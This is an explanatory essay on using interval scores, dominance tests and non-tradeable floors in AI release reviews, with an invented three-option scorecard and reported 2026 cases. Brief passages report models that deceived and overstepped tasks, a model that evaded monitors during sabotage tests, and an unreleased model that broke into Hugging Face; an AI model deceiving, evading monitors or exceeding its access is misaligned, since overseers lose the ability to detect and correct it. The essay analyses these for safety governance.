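# Interval Scores and Dominance Tests in AI Release Reviews

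## Release reviews, scorecards and deciding from ranges

In a release review, a developer or an outside body decides whether and how to deploy an AI model. Several raters, who may be people or other AI models, judge the release options on several criteria, such as how well an option guards against misuse and how much good it does for users. They often disagree about how well an option does on a criterion and how much that criterion should count. Preference programming, a branch of decision analysis, handles such disagreements by replacing each uncertain number with a range. The analyst then checks whether one option beats another whatever exact numbers the raters later agree on within those ranges. If it does, the raters can drop the weaker option and stop arguing about its scores. Otherwise, the analyst can look for the disagreements that keep the comparison open.

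### What a release review decides

Besides releasing a model to everyone or shelving it, developers can restrict it to certain customers or uses, delay it until better safeguards are ready, or keep it for their own staff.

In April 2026, Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* explains that this was largely because the model, in testing, found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, a skill as useful to attackers as to defenders. Anthropic gave access to a number of organizations that maintain important software, on terms that limit them to cybersecurity work. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its thresholds for catastrophic risk, did not require this restriction, so the decision was a matter of judgment. Early signs of the model's strength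 had already worried Anthropic enough to hold a 24-hour alignment review, which checked whether the model behaved as its developers intended, before staff could use it widely inside the company. It was the first time Anthropic had held such a review.

OpenAI treated two closely related models very differently within a month. It paused GPT-6 Astra after the model triggered safety protocols, then released it about a month later (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*). At release, OpenAI limited the model to defensive uses in cybersecurity and planned to open stronger functions in stages through Daybreak, a program for defenders (ITmedia NEWS, 2026, *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開*).

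At the end of September, OpenAI canceled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026) wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that observers had expected a major improvement, especially at tasks done without human help. But the model did badly on alignment tests. According to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described it as more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to overstep its task. Usefulness alone favored releasing the model and alignment alone favored holding it, so the decision required weighing one against the other.

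Some decisions cover more than one model. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on November 30 Anthropic paused the general release of all new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development.

The people who supply the evidence usually don't make the decision. At Anthropic, subject-matter experts write up their findings on a model's capabilities and colleagues comment. The Responsible Scaling Officer then determines how the model changes the company's risk assessment. Outside groups, including government bodies, also tested Mythos Preview for cyber risk, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also combines internal and outside tests. The company tested for hallucination, deception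 and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), and the UK AI Security Institute and the safety lab Apollo Research contributed alignment evaluations. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says the company has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have much the same access as employees.

Management usually has the final say. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which an outside panel grades AI companies, urged OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. It also found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. Governments sometimes intervene. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release, citing national security.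 Jackson thought OpenAI had probably been right about GPT-6.1 Astra, but argued that no private company should be making such decisions. A scoring method doesn't settle who should decide, but it can give whoever does a clear record of what the raters thought.

### Why raters still disagree when the decision is due

One difficulty is that the most objective tests are the first to stop being informative. Mythos Preview reached the ceiling of many of Anthropic's most objective tests, so they could no longer measure how much stronger it was. The company relied instead on performance trends, which it called highly noisy, and on reports from staff who had used the model, which it called inherently subjective. Late in the evaluation, it also discovered oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating what its models could do. Two careful raters could reach quite different scores from this evidence.

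Raters may also mean different things by the same criterion. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model to date by nearly every available measure, and in the same document judged the risk from misalignment to be very low but higher than for earlier models. Both can be true because the model misbehaved rarely but was capable enough for a rare lapse to be serious. A rater who scores how often a model misbehaves will therefore give it a higher mark than one who scores the damage it could do.

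People can also agree on the evidence but dispute what to do about it. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to describe a debate at both companies in November. Staff disagreed about whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use instead of releasing them to the public, and whether to train new ones at all. Some insiders thought researchers could work out how to control the most advanced models, while others were unconvinced. The safety of internal use was also in dispute. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills.

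More testing could narrow disagreement about whether a safeguard works, but it would help much less with disagreement about how to weigh benefits to users against safety. Reviewers who wait for agreement on both may miss their deadline, and delaying the release is one of the options they are reviewing.

### The scorecard as a model

A scorecard sets such a debate out in numbers. It has a row for each option and a column for each criterion. Each cell holds a score from 0 to 100, and higher is always better, so a high score on misuse safety means little danger of misuse. Each criterion also has a weight, which is how much a move from 0 to 100 on that criterion counts relative to the same move on the others. The weights sum to 1. The total value of an option is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the weight of its criterion:

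V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here v₁ is the option's score on the first criterion, w₁ is that criterion's weight, and n is the number of criteria. Decision analysts have long used this formula. Salo and Hämäläinen note in *Preference Programming*, a review of the field, that such a sum can represent a person's preferences if those preferences satisfy certain axioms of rational choice. Safety reviewers may dislike that the formula lets points gained on one criterion make up for points lost on another, at a rate fixed by the weights, unless the review sets a floor that no advantage elsewhere can offset.

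The *AI Safety Index* is roughly this kind of scorecard, though it grades companies rather than releases. For the summer 2026 edition, seven reviewers graded nine companies in six areas and could each decide how to weight the evidence. The Future of Life Institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential. Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale that runs up to 4.3, and OpenAI came second with 2.28. A reader cannot tell from the averages whether all seven reviewers put Anthropic ahead or whether a few generous marks raised its average above OpenAI's. That may not matter much for a public ranking, but it could matter a great deal in a release review, because a panel that agrees on the order of two options can act on it even if its members disagree about the marks.

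A first search of public documents found no record of a developer or evaluator using preference programming to decide on a model release. The search was brief and companies publish only part of their deliberations, so unreported use is possible. Anthropic describes updating its risk assessments through written findings, internal feedback and one officer's determination. The description does not mention score ranges or weights.

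### Deciding from ranges

When raters supply only ranges, one option dominates another if its total is at least as high under every combination of scores and weights that the ranges allow, and higher under at least one. Raters cannot reverse that order by later choosing exact numbers within those ranges.

Analysts developed much of the early mathematics in the 1980s, often under the name "partial information" or "incomplete information". *Value of Agreement in Decision Analysis* (Pape, 2020) cites work by Sarin from as early as 1977. ARIADNE, a method from White and colleagues, let users enter upper and lower bounds on scores and constrain the weights, for instance by stating that one criterion counts at least as much as another. Hazen (1986) kept the scores exact and left only the weights open. Weber asked people to compare whole options and inferred the scores and weights from their answers.

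Salo and Hämäläinen credit the term "preference programming" to Arbel. Arbel (1989), in *Approximate articulation of preference and priority derivation*, began from the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a technique in which people compare items two at a time and state the strength of their preference on a scale from 1 to 9. Some people resisted naming a single number because they were unsure which one was right, and Arbel proposed letting them give a range. The proposal had a flaw. *Approximate articulation of preference and priority derivation: A comment* (1991) showed that Arbel's solution was wrong for inconsistent judgments, which are the more common case. (Someone who rates A twice as important as B, and B twice as important as C, but A only three times as important as C, has been inconsistent.)

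*Preference Assessment by Imprecise Ratio Statements* (Salo and Hämäläinen, 1992) introduced the PAIRS method. The user states how many times more important one criterion is than another, and can give ranges for both these ratios and the scores. Linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a sum under constraints, converts these statements into a range for each option's total and a list of which options dominate which. The user can then tighten a range and see what changes. *Preference programming through approximate ratio comparisons* (1995) used interval judgments similarly in hierarchical weighting, the family of methods that includes Arbel's starting point. "Preference programming" later became the general name for methods that combine ranges with dominance tests and rules for choosing among the remaining options.

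Salo and Hämäläinen give several reasons for working this way. Exact estimates of how an option will perform may not exist before the decision, or may cost too much to obtain. People may distrust the result if an analyst pushes them to be more precise than they feel able to be. It is good practice in any case to check whether a recommendation holds under plausible changes in its inputs.

Saving effort is a weaker reason to use ranges for AI releases than for many other decisions. In *Preference Programming* (2004), an earlier version of their review, Salo and Hämäläinen observe that the effort of collecting exact numbers is negligible compared with the stakes in some decisions, such as where to put a large facility. Releasing a frontier model looks more like choosing such a site than making an everyday purchase, and if another week of discussion would bring the raters to well-founded agreement,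 the developer should probably spend the week. The better argument for ranges is that another week may not bring agreement, because nobody can measure in advance everything that attackers will do with a model once they have it.

Ranges have drawbacks too. A person who gives a range must supply two numbers instead of one, and Salo and Hämäläinen warn that wide ranges are unlikely to single out a preferred option. A panel can avoid the extra work by using the method from the workshops Pape describes, where each participant scores the options alone, with one number per cell, and the range for each cell runs from the lowest score to the highest. The group can then eliminate some options before agreeing on exact scores for them. Wide ranges are harder to avoid, because they reflect real disagreement among the participants.

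### The running example

In this invented case, a developer has finished training a model and must choose among three options in its release review. General release would open the model to anyone who signs up. Staged release would start with vetted organizations and widen access in steps. Hold would limit the model to the developer's own staff for now.

The raters score each option on three criteria. Misuse safety is protection against people using the model to do harm, and misalignment safety is protection against harm from the model's own unintended behavior. User benefit is the good the model does for its users. The raters have not agreed on exact scores or weights.

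| | Misuse safety | Misalignment safety | User benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 10–30 | 40–55 | 80–90 |
| Staged release | 55–75 | 60–75 | 70–80 |
| Hold | 80–95 | 65–85 | 5–25 |
| *Allowed weight* | 0.30–0.50 | 0.20–0.40 | 0.20–0.35 |

Hold scores below 100 on both kinds of safety because outsiders might steal the model and the model can still misbehave on the developer's own systems. Hold gets a few points for benefit because the work that staff do with the model may eventually reach users.

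The weights must sum to 1, so the raters cannot choose them independently. If misuse safety has a weight of 0.50, the other two criteria share the remaining 0.50. Misalignment safety can then have at most 0.30, because user benefit must have at least 0.20.

An ordinary scorecard would need one number in every cell. Suppose the review takes the midpoint of each score range and sets the weights at 0.40 for misuse safety, 0.30 for misalignment safety and 0.30 for user benefit. The total for staged release is then

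0.40 × 65 + 0.30 × 67.5 + 0.30 × 75 = 68.75

The same calculation gives 62 for hold and 47.75 for general release. Staged release wins, with almost seven points to spare over hold.

If the weights stay the same but staged release gets the lowest score in each of its ranges and hold gets the highest in each of its own, staged release falls to 61 and hold rises to 71. All of these scores are possible under the review's ranges, so staged release's lead over hold came from the choice of midpoints. A decision maker who saw only the midpoint totals could not know this.

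## Defining the options, the criteria and the limits that cannot be traded

Totals like these help a panel decide which option is best, but a release review may also have to decide whether an option is safe enough to consider at all. General release, for example, might do more good than any other option and still leave too much danger of misuse. The panel needs weights to pick the best option, because it must balance strengths on one criterion against weaknesses on another, but it can check an option against a limit just by judging which side of the limit the option falls on.

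### What the companies' own rules require

Limits are common in developers' published safety policies. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found conditions for halting deployment in nine.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets separate High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches High in any area, OpenAI may release it only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At Critical, the safeguards must also be in place during development. Low capability in biology does not offset high capability in cybersecurity. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, weighs the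 evidence on whether the safeguards suffice, which does not include user benefit. It can recommend deployment, ask for more testing or find the safeguards inadequate. Top management makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first conclude that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

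These rules may not last. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI said in August that the framework no longer fit the systems it was building. One of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI still judged GPT-6 Astra by the existing thresholds in September, and a search in early December found no finished replacement for the framework.

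Google DeepMind also treats each risk area separately. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, as quoted by METR, defines "critical capability levels" for misuse, machine learning research and misalignment. At these levels, a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer takes measures against it. A model reaches a level through what it can do in that area, so a good result in another area cannot bring it back below the level. It is less clear who could stop a release, which the AI Safety Index criticised.

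Anthropic has moved from limits that cannot be traded toward weighing risks against benefits. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the original policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, the company's experts assess the risk that remains from each threat and then the overall risk. The company must then explain whether the benefits justify that risk, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. Benefits can therefore offset risk, but this is a matter of judgment. The policy states no weights and has no rule on whether a low risk from one threat can make up for a high risk from another.

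Anthropic made the change because the total danger depends on every developer. It argues that if a careful company paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The weakness of this argument is that every developer can make it about the others. The policy partly guards against this by requiring the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, to approve any decision to go ahead in which a comparison with competitors plays a major role.

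Anthropic still commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own measures reduce risk at least as much as theirs. Anthropic can also impose limits at its own discretion. The pause that Eadicicco reported in November covers the general release of every new advanced model, however useful.

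### When a weighted sum is legitimate

A weighted sum suits a review only if the raters accept trade-offs between the criteria and those trade-offs do not depend on the other scores. For example, the amount of user benefit a rater would give up for ten more points of misuse safety must be the same at every misalignment safety score. Decision analysts call this condition preferential independence.

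Safety measures often violate it. Suppose a panel scored two protections against misuse as separate criteria: the model's refusals, and a monitor that stops harmful use the model fails to refuse. An attack succeeds only if it gets past both. If refusals miss half of all attacks, replacing a monitor that misses 50% with one that misses 10% cuts successful attacks from 25 in 100 to 5. If refusals miss only a tenth, the same replacement cuts them from 5 in 100 to 1. (These figures assume that the monitor catches attacks that got past the refusals as easily as any others.) The better monitor therefore prevents 20 attacks in 100 when refusals are weak but only 4 when they are strong, so it justifies giving up much more user benefit in the first case. No single weight for monitoring can be right in both cases. The panel can avoid this problem by scoring the combined result, which is why the running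 example treats misuse safety as a single criterion.

GPT-6 Astra raises a similar difficulty. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but harder to monitor. Astra has more control over its written reasoning, and when testers told it to evade the company's monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes did. Monitoring matters more the more often a model oversteps, so a panel would do better to judge alignment and monitorability together than to give each a fixed weight. Lower monitorability can also make the alignment evidence harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. If the flags came partly from reading the model's reasoning, some of the drop could reflect misbehavior that had become harder to detect.

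A weighted sum can handle criteria that move together, as long as a point on each criterion is always worth the same amount. For example, OpenAI warned in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Such safeguards raise the score for misuse safety and lower the score for user benefit, and the sum correctly includes both effects.

Raters may also find a trade-off unacceptable even when its rate is constant. The running example allows weights of 0.30 for misuse safety and 0.35 for each of the other criteria. A gain of 30 points in user benefit then cancels a loss of 35 points in misuse safety, since each is worth 10.5 weighted points. If two releases have equal misalignment scores, one with 15 for misuse safety and 90 for user benefit would tie with one that has 50 and 60. Raters who would never accept a misuse safety score of 15 need to set a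 floor for that criterion.

### Testing a floor against a range

With exact scores, an option is either above a floor or below it. With ranges, an option passes if its lowest possible score reaches the floor and fails if even its highest possible score falls short. Otherwise the result is undecided. In the running example, two possible floors for misuse safety give these results:

| | Misuse safety | Floor of 50 | Floor of 60 |
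|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 10–30 | Fails | Fails |
| Staged release | 55–75 | Passes | Undecided |
| Hold | 80–95 | Passes | Passes |

A floor of 50 rules out general release before anyone discusses weights, however much weight they then give to user benefit.

The panel can't yet tell whether staged release meets the floor of 60, but it can settle this without agreeing on an exact score. A rater who favors 62 and another who favors 75 can both accept "at least 60". If every rater does, the range narrows to 60–75, and the lowest possible total for staged release rises from 61 to 63 under the weights used for the midpoint totals. Until then, the panel shouldn't use staged release to eliminate other options, because it might drop an option that staged release beats and later have to reject staged release for scoring below the floor.

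The panel should set the floor before anyone sees the scores. Otherwise, a rater who dislikes staged release could rule it out by arguing for a floor of 76.

Companies have already had to act before knowing whether a model had crossed a threshold. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It tightened security, paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet the stricter requirements, and kept testing. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for developing exploits, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the material before, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that the model was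 over the threshold. It released Astra two days later because it judged the new safeguards sufficient. Crossing the capability threshold meant that the release needed stronger protection, but did not forbid it. A floor on misuse safety should likewise apply to the model with its safeguards in place.

Anthropic (2026) had a similar doubt in February, when it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for AI research capability. But it found that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it liked. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although its policy required a case of this kind only for models over the threshold.

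A clear pass can still be wrong if every rater makes the same mistake, because the whole range can then be well above the floor while the true score is below it. The model that broke into Hugging Face was running without monitoring because, according to the chief scientist's account in Constantin, OpenAI had underestimated what it could do.

### Other ways to build in a limit

A panel can judge each option by its worst risk area instead of applying a floor first. Microsoft's framework has evaluators rate each tracked capability as a low, medium, high or critical risk. Under a highest-risk-category rule, the model's overall rating would be the worst of these, so a single critical rating would make the whole model critical.

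On the scorecard, this means taking the lower of an option's two safety scores, which gives 10–30 for general release, 55–75 for staged release and 65–85 for hold. The rule needs no weights, and a high score cannot offset a low one. But it treats a 60 for misuse safety as being as serious as a 60 for misalignment safety, and it gives no credit for improvements outside the worst area. It also favors hold because it ignores user benefit. If the panel uses the rule only to set a minimum, it effectively sets the same floor for both safety criteria. Separate floors are more flexible, since misuse may call for a stricter limit than misalignment, and the panel can still use weights to compare the options that pass.

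The recruitment panel in Pape's case study built the limit into the scores themselves. A rater who thought a candidate failed a minimum gave a prohibitive score of minus 300. Suppose one rater does this to staged release on misuse safety. The range for that cell now runs from −300 to 75. With weights of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, the lowest possible total is

0.40 × (−300) + 0.30 × 60 + 0.30 × 70 = −81

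The highest possible total is still 76.5, so staged release stays on the list. But one rater has blocked the panel from settling on it, because its total might be negative and the panel can therefore no longer show that it beats an option with ordinary scores.

This veto lasts only until the panel agrees on the score. If the others persuade the rater that the safeguards are adequate, the range returns to 55–75. If the rater persuades them instead, the highest possible total drops to −73.5 and staged release is ruled out. The veto is useful when one rater knows of a danger that the others have missed, and it doesn't require the panel to agree on a floor in advance. A rater could also block an option simply because they dislike it, so the panel should ask for a reason.

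How much a score of −300 lowers an option's total depends on the criterion's weight. An option that scores −300 on one criterion and 100 on all the others has a total of 100 − 400w, where w is the weight of the failed criterion. That total is negative only if w is above 0.25. In the running example, misalignment safety can have a weight as low as 0.20, which would leave a total of 20. On a longer scorecard, a criterion with a weight of 0.05 would leave 80, which might win. A prohibitive score is still a trade-off, though a very steep one, so a panel that wants an absolute limit should use a floor.

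### Options that nobody listed

None of these tests can show that a better option is missing from the table. Suppose the panel had listed only general release and hold. A floor of 50 for misuse safety would rule out general release and leave only hold, with a user benefit of 5–25. Hold would then look like the only responsible choice, although staged release passes the same floor and has a user benefit of 70–80.

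When people argue about whether to release a model, they can easily overlook the option of a narrower release. With Astra, OpenAI at first held back only the most advanced cybersecurity functions. If staged release stayed undecided at a floor of 60, the panel in the running example could likewise withhold the functions that worry the raters most and score the narrower version as a fourth option.

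The description of each option needs to include details such as who gets access, which functions stay off and what monitoring runs, so that all raters score the same thing. One rater may give staged release 55 for misuse safety because they picture a thousand organizations in the first stage, while another gives it 75 because they picture ten. Their scores could differ by 20 points even if they agree completely about the model's dangers.

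## Collecting scores and turning them into ranges

Raters who have the same option in mind may still mean different things by the same number. One rater may give staged release a 70 for misuse safety because it is safer than most models on the market, while another may use 70 to mean that seven in ten attacks would fail. The panel should therefore agree in words on what the scores mean before anyone scores.

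### Giving the numbers a meaning

For misuse safety, the panel in the running example might write:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Anyone who signs up can get the model's full help with a serious attack |
| 50 | A skilled group can get that help after several weeks of work |
| 100 | Attackers gain nothing that they couldn't already get elsewhere |

These descriptions are about what attackers can do, so they apply to every option. They also make a floor easier to discuss, because a floor of 50 now means excluding any option that would give a skilled group dangerous help within days.

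Equal steps in score have to represent equal differences in value, because the formula for an option's total counts a rise from 0 to 50 as much as a rise from 50 to 100. If the raters think the first rise matters more, they should score the middle description above 50.

CoBench is an internal Anthropic test in which a model diagnoses technical problems that the company's engineers have already solved. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model that could fully replace the company's research staff should score at least 85% on it. Without that threshold, readers could not tell whether a score of 60% was reassuring.

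Each rater then scores every option, working alone. If they scored aloud, a senior colleague who spoke first could pull the others toward their number, narrowing the range without any new information. Once all the scores are in, the panel discusses the widest gaps. Some will come from a misread description, which is easy to fix, and others from different views of the evidence. Raters can revise their scores after the discussion, but they should write down why. The panel should also keep the first scores, so that anyone can later check whether a range narrowed because of new information or because someone deferred to a colleague.

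### Three ways to build a range

The simplest range, used in the workshops Pape describes, runs from the lowest rater's score to the highest. Suppose the running example's range of 55–75 for staged release on misuse safety came from four raters' scores of 55, 62, 70 and 75. The panel can ask the raters who gave the lowest and highest scores to explain them, but the range doesn't show how unsure each rater is. If all four had said 65, the range would have been a single point, however little they knew about the safeguards. Raters who trust the same flawed test can also agree closely on a wrong score.

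The width of this kind of range also depends on the number of raters. An extra rater can widen it but never narrow it. If raters' scores follow a bell curve, five raters will on average produce a range about twice as wide as two raters.

The panel can instead ask each rater for the lowest and highest score they consider plausible. Suppose the four answer 45–65, 50–70, 60–80 and 68–85. The first and last intervals don't overlap, so no single score is plausible to everyone. To respect all four opinions, the panel must use 45–85. Staged release passed a floor of 50 when its range was 55–75, but with 45–85 the result is undecided. Averaging the ends would give a narrower range of about 56–75, but it would exclude part of every rater's interval, so any rater could fairly reject a conclusion the panel drew from it.

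Test results can supply a statistical interval. Before releasing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, Anthropic looked for failures in 886 day-to-day uses by its staff. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two lists 41 cases (4.6%) in which the model stated an unverified guess as fact. If the 886 uses were a random sample, a standard 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 3.4% to 6.2%. That interval accounts only for sampling error. It doesn't include any guesses that the search missed (Anthropic used Claude itself to search), and it doesn't show how much harm such a guess would do outside the company.

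Anthropic calculates a different kind of interval for its capability index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. It recomputes the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and takes the interval from the spread of the results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives that model a score of 162.1 (interval 158.0 to 167.3) and Mythos 5 a score of 161.3 (interval 157.3 to 165.4). The company treats the two as statistically indistinguishable. These intervals show how much the result depends on the choice of benchmarks. An important skill that none of the benchmarks test will be missing from every recalculation.

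A fault in the test can affect a score more than chance does. In June, Anthropic found that it had been running one test on machines with different processors. In this test, a model tries to make a small language model train faster. On fixed hardware, the average speedup for Claude Opus 4.7 rose from about 35 times to 51 times. An interval based on the spread of the original trials could have missed the higher average if most of those trials had run on slower machines.

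When a panel has test data, it can show the raters the statistical interval before they score and ask them to widen it to account for whatever the test left out. The raters' intervals are then the most complete of the three kinds, provided people can judge how uncertain they are.

### How often stated intervals contain the truth

People tend to give intervals that are too narrow. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) note in *Overconfidence in interval estimates* that intervals people are 90% sure of typically contain the true value about half the time. They asked information technology professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego, about both the technology industry and the university, so each group knew one subject much better than the other. The experts' intervals were centered closer to the truth but were also narrower. These two effects canceled out, so experts were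 about as overconfident as novices.

Changing how experts are asked for a range can make them somewhat less overconfident. In *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010) asked specialists in public health and ecology for realistic lowest and highest values and a best guess. They then asked how confident each expert was that the interval contained the true value. Adjusted to 80% confidence, the intervals contained the true value 68% of the time. The experts were still overconfident, but much less so than in earlier studies. A release panel could easily ask the same four questions.

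Raters of AI releases have fewer chances to learn from their mistakes than these experts did. If a developer holds a model back, nobody finds out how much misuse a general release would have caused. A panel can still test its raters on questions that will soon have answers, such as the results of evaluations still running. If too few of their intervals contain the answer, the panel should widen the ranges.

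Small errors add up when the panel compares whole options. In the running example, comparing two options on three criteria uses six score ranges. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true score, and the misses are independent, all six will contain it only 53% of the time. The study of technology professionals suggests that the chance may be 50% for intervals that people call 90% sure, and in that case the figure falls below 2%. Some misses do no harm, such as when the better option turns out even better than its range allowed. But the guarantee that one option wins whatever the exact scores applies only to scores inside the ranges.

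### Giving every option the same scrutiny

Ranges can also mislead if the raters study some options more carefully than others. Salo and Hämäläinen recommend that analysts assess every option equally thoroughly and ask for all ranges at the same confidence level. Otherwise an option may win because of how the raters examined it.

They demonstrate this with two options, one criterion and the maximax rule, which picks the option with the highest possible score. Let v be an option's true score, as a fraction of the maximum, and let r = 1/(1 − v), so that a better score gives a larger r. The raters don't know r, but they can supply an upper bound

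r′ = r × ε

where ε is an error of at least 1. Maximax picks the option with the larger r′.

Suppose both options truly score 0.60, so that r is 2.5 for each. The raters know the first option well, so they set its upper bound only slightly too high, with ε = 1.2. This gives an upper bound of r′ = 3, or a score of 0.67. They have barely looked at the second option, so they cautiously allow a wider margin, with ε = 2. This gives r′ = 5, or a score of 0.80. Maximax picks the second option, although the two are equally good.

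Salo and Hämäläinen call the treatment of two options equitable if the decision rule is as likely to pick the first when the second is better as to pick the second when the first is better. They show that this holds when the errors for both options follow the same probability distribution, and hardly ever otherwise. So an analyst shouldn't use a 90% interval for one option and a 50% interval for another, and no one should apply a decision rule before the raters have scored every option.

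In the running example, widening a single range can change which option maximax picks. With weights of 0.40 for misuse safety and 0.30 for each of the other criteria, the highest possible total is 76.5 for staged release and 71 for hold, so maximax picks staged release. Suppose nobody had time to study how much the staff's work with the model would eventually help users, so the panel widened hold's range for user benefit from 5–25 to 0–50. Hold's highest possible total would then rise to 78.5, and maximax would pick hold instead.

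A rule that picks the option with the highest worst-case total favors options that have been studied more closely. The lowest possible total is 61 for staged release and 53 for hold, so the rule picks staged release. If the panel had studied the safeguards for staged release less closely and used a misuse safety range of 30–90 instead of 55–75, its lowest total would be 51, and the rule would pick hold. A developer that wanted a particular release could exploit this by paying for more evidence about it than about the alternatives, even if all the evidence was honest.

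Ranges can differ in width even when the panel scrutinizes every option equally. Staff already use the model, so the raters may know more about the risks of holding than about the risks of a release that hasn't happened. The panel should ask for the same confidence level and put in the same effort for each option, then accept the widths that result.

Salo and Hämäläinen add that unequal treatment matters less if the panel will only accept an option that dominates the others, because further information within the ranges can't overturn that result. They still advise equal treatment, since the panel can't know in advance whether one option will dominate. A stronger reason in a safety review is that one option may appear to dominate when it does not if the raters have made a range too narrow. This is most likely for an option they examined hastily but felt sure about.

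The right confidence level depends on how many options there are and how similar they are. With many options, Salo and Hämäläinen suggest starting with wide intervals that almost certainly contain the true scores, which may be enough to eliminate several options, and then narrowing the intervals for the rest. With a few similar options, wide intervals probably won't eliminate any, so they suggest it may be better to start with narrower ones, such as 50% intervals. Even if a release review has only three options, a 50% interval is a poor basis for a safety decision, because the true score would fall outside it half the time.

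### The staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Most of the company's automated tests could no longer rule this out because the model had done so well on them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports that the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

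The survey asked whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that helps it do tasks). Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users. Anthropic worried that their work might be unusually easy to automate, so this time it included staff from general research channels and infrastructure roles. It recognized that people who had used the model less might also judge it less well. It did not decide beforehand how many positive answers would mean the model had crossed the threshold.

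Eleven people said a replacement was unlikely. Three thought it likely with the improvements, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic contacted those five because several had given other answers that seemed to conflict with this one. For example, some doubted that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic concluded that each of the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It reported that 0 of 16 participants believed the model could become a replacement.

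That overstated the agreement. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reported that one of the five never directly answered the question, even in the follow-up. Anthropic had told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR thought it more accurate to report fifteen answers below 50% and one person who did not directly answer, and it expected Anthropic to correct its risk report. Anthropic could veto the review's publication but removed nothing from it.

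METR's more serious objection was to the answer options, the lowest of which was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at one in a thousand would have had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. Each "unlikely" therefore gives a range of 0 to 50%, and collecting sixteen or even 1,600 of them would not narrow it. No set of answers could have shown that the chance was below 1%. A model that can replace junior researchers won't necessarily cause a catastrophe, but Anthropic's case that the risk was very low depended on the model lacking that ability.

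If "already possible" counts as 100%, the first answers ran from 0 to 100%. The follow-ups then narrowed this range from the top, because Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied more risk. Some of the eleven it didn't question might also have misread the question, perhaps by imagining a harder job, or might have become more worried on reflection. It was reasonable to query contradictory answers, but Anthropic could have checked all sixteen for contradictions. Staff estimates of how much the model raised their own productivity ran from 30% to 700%, and Anthropic should also have questioned anyone near the top of that range who answered "unlikely". The person who never answered directly should have counted as 0 to 100%, or not at all.

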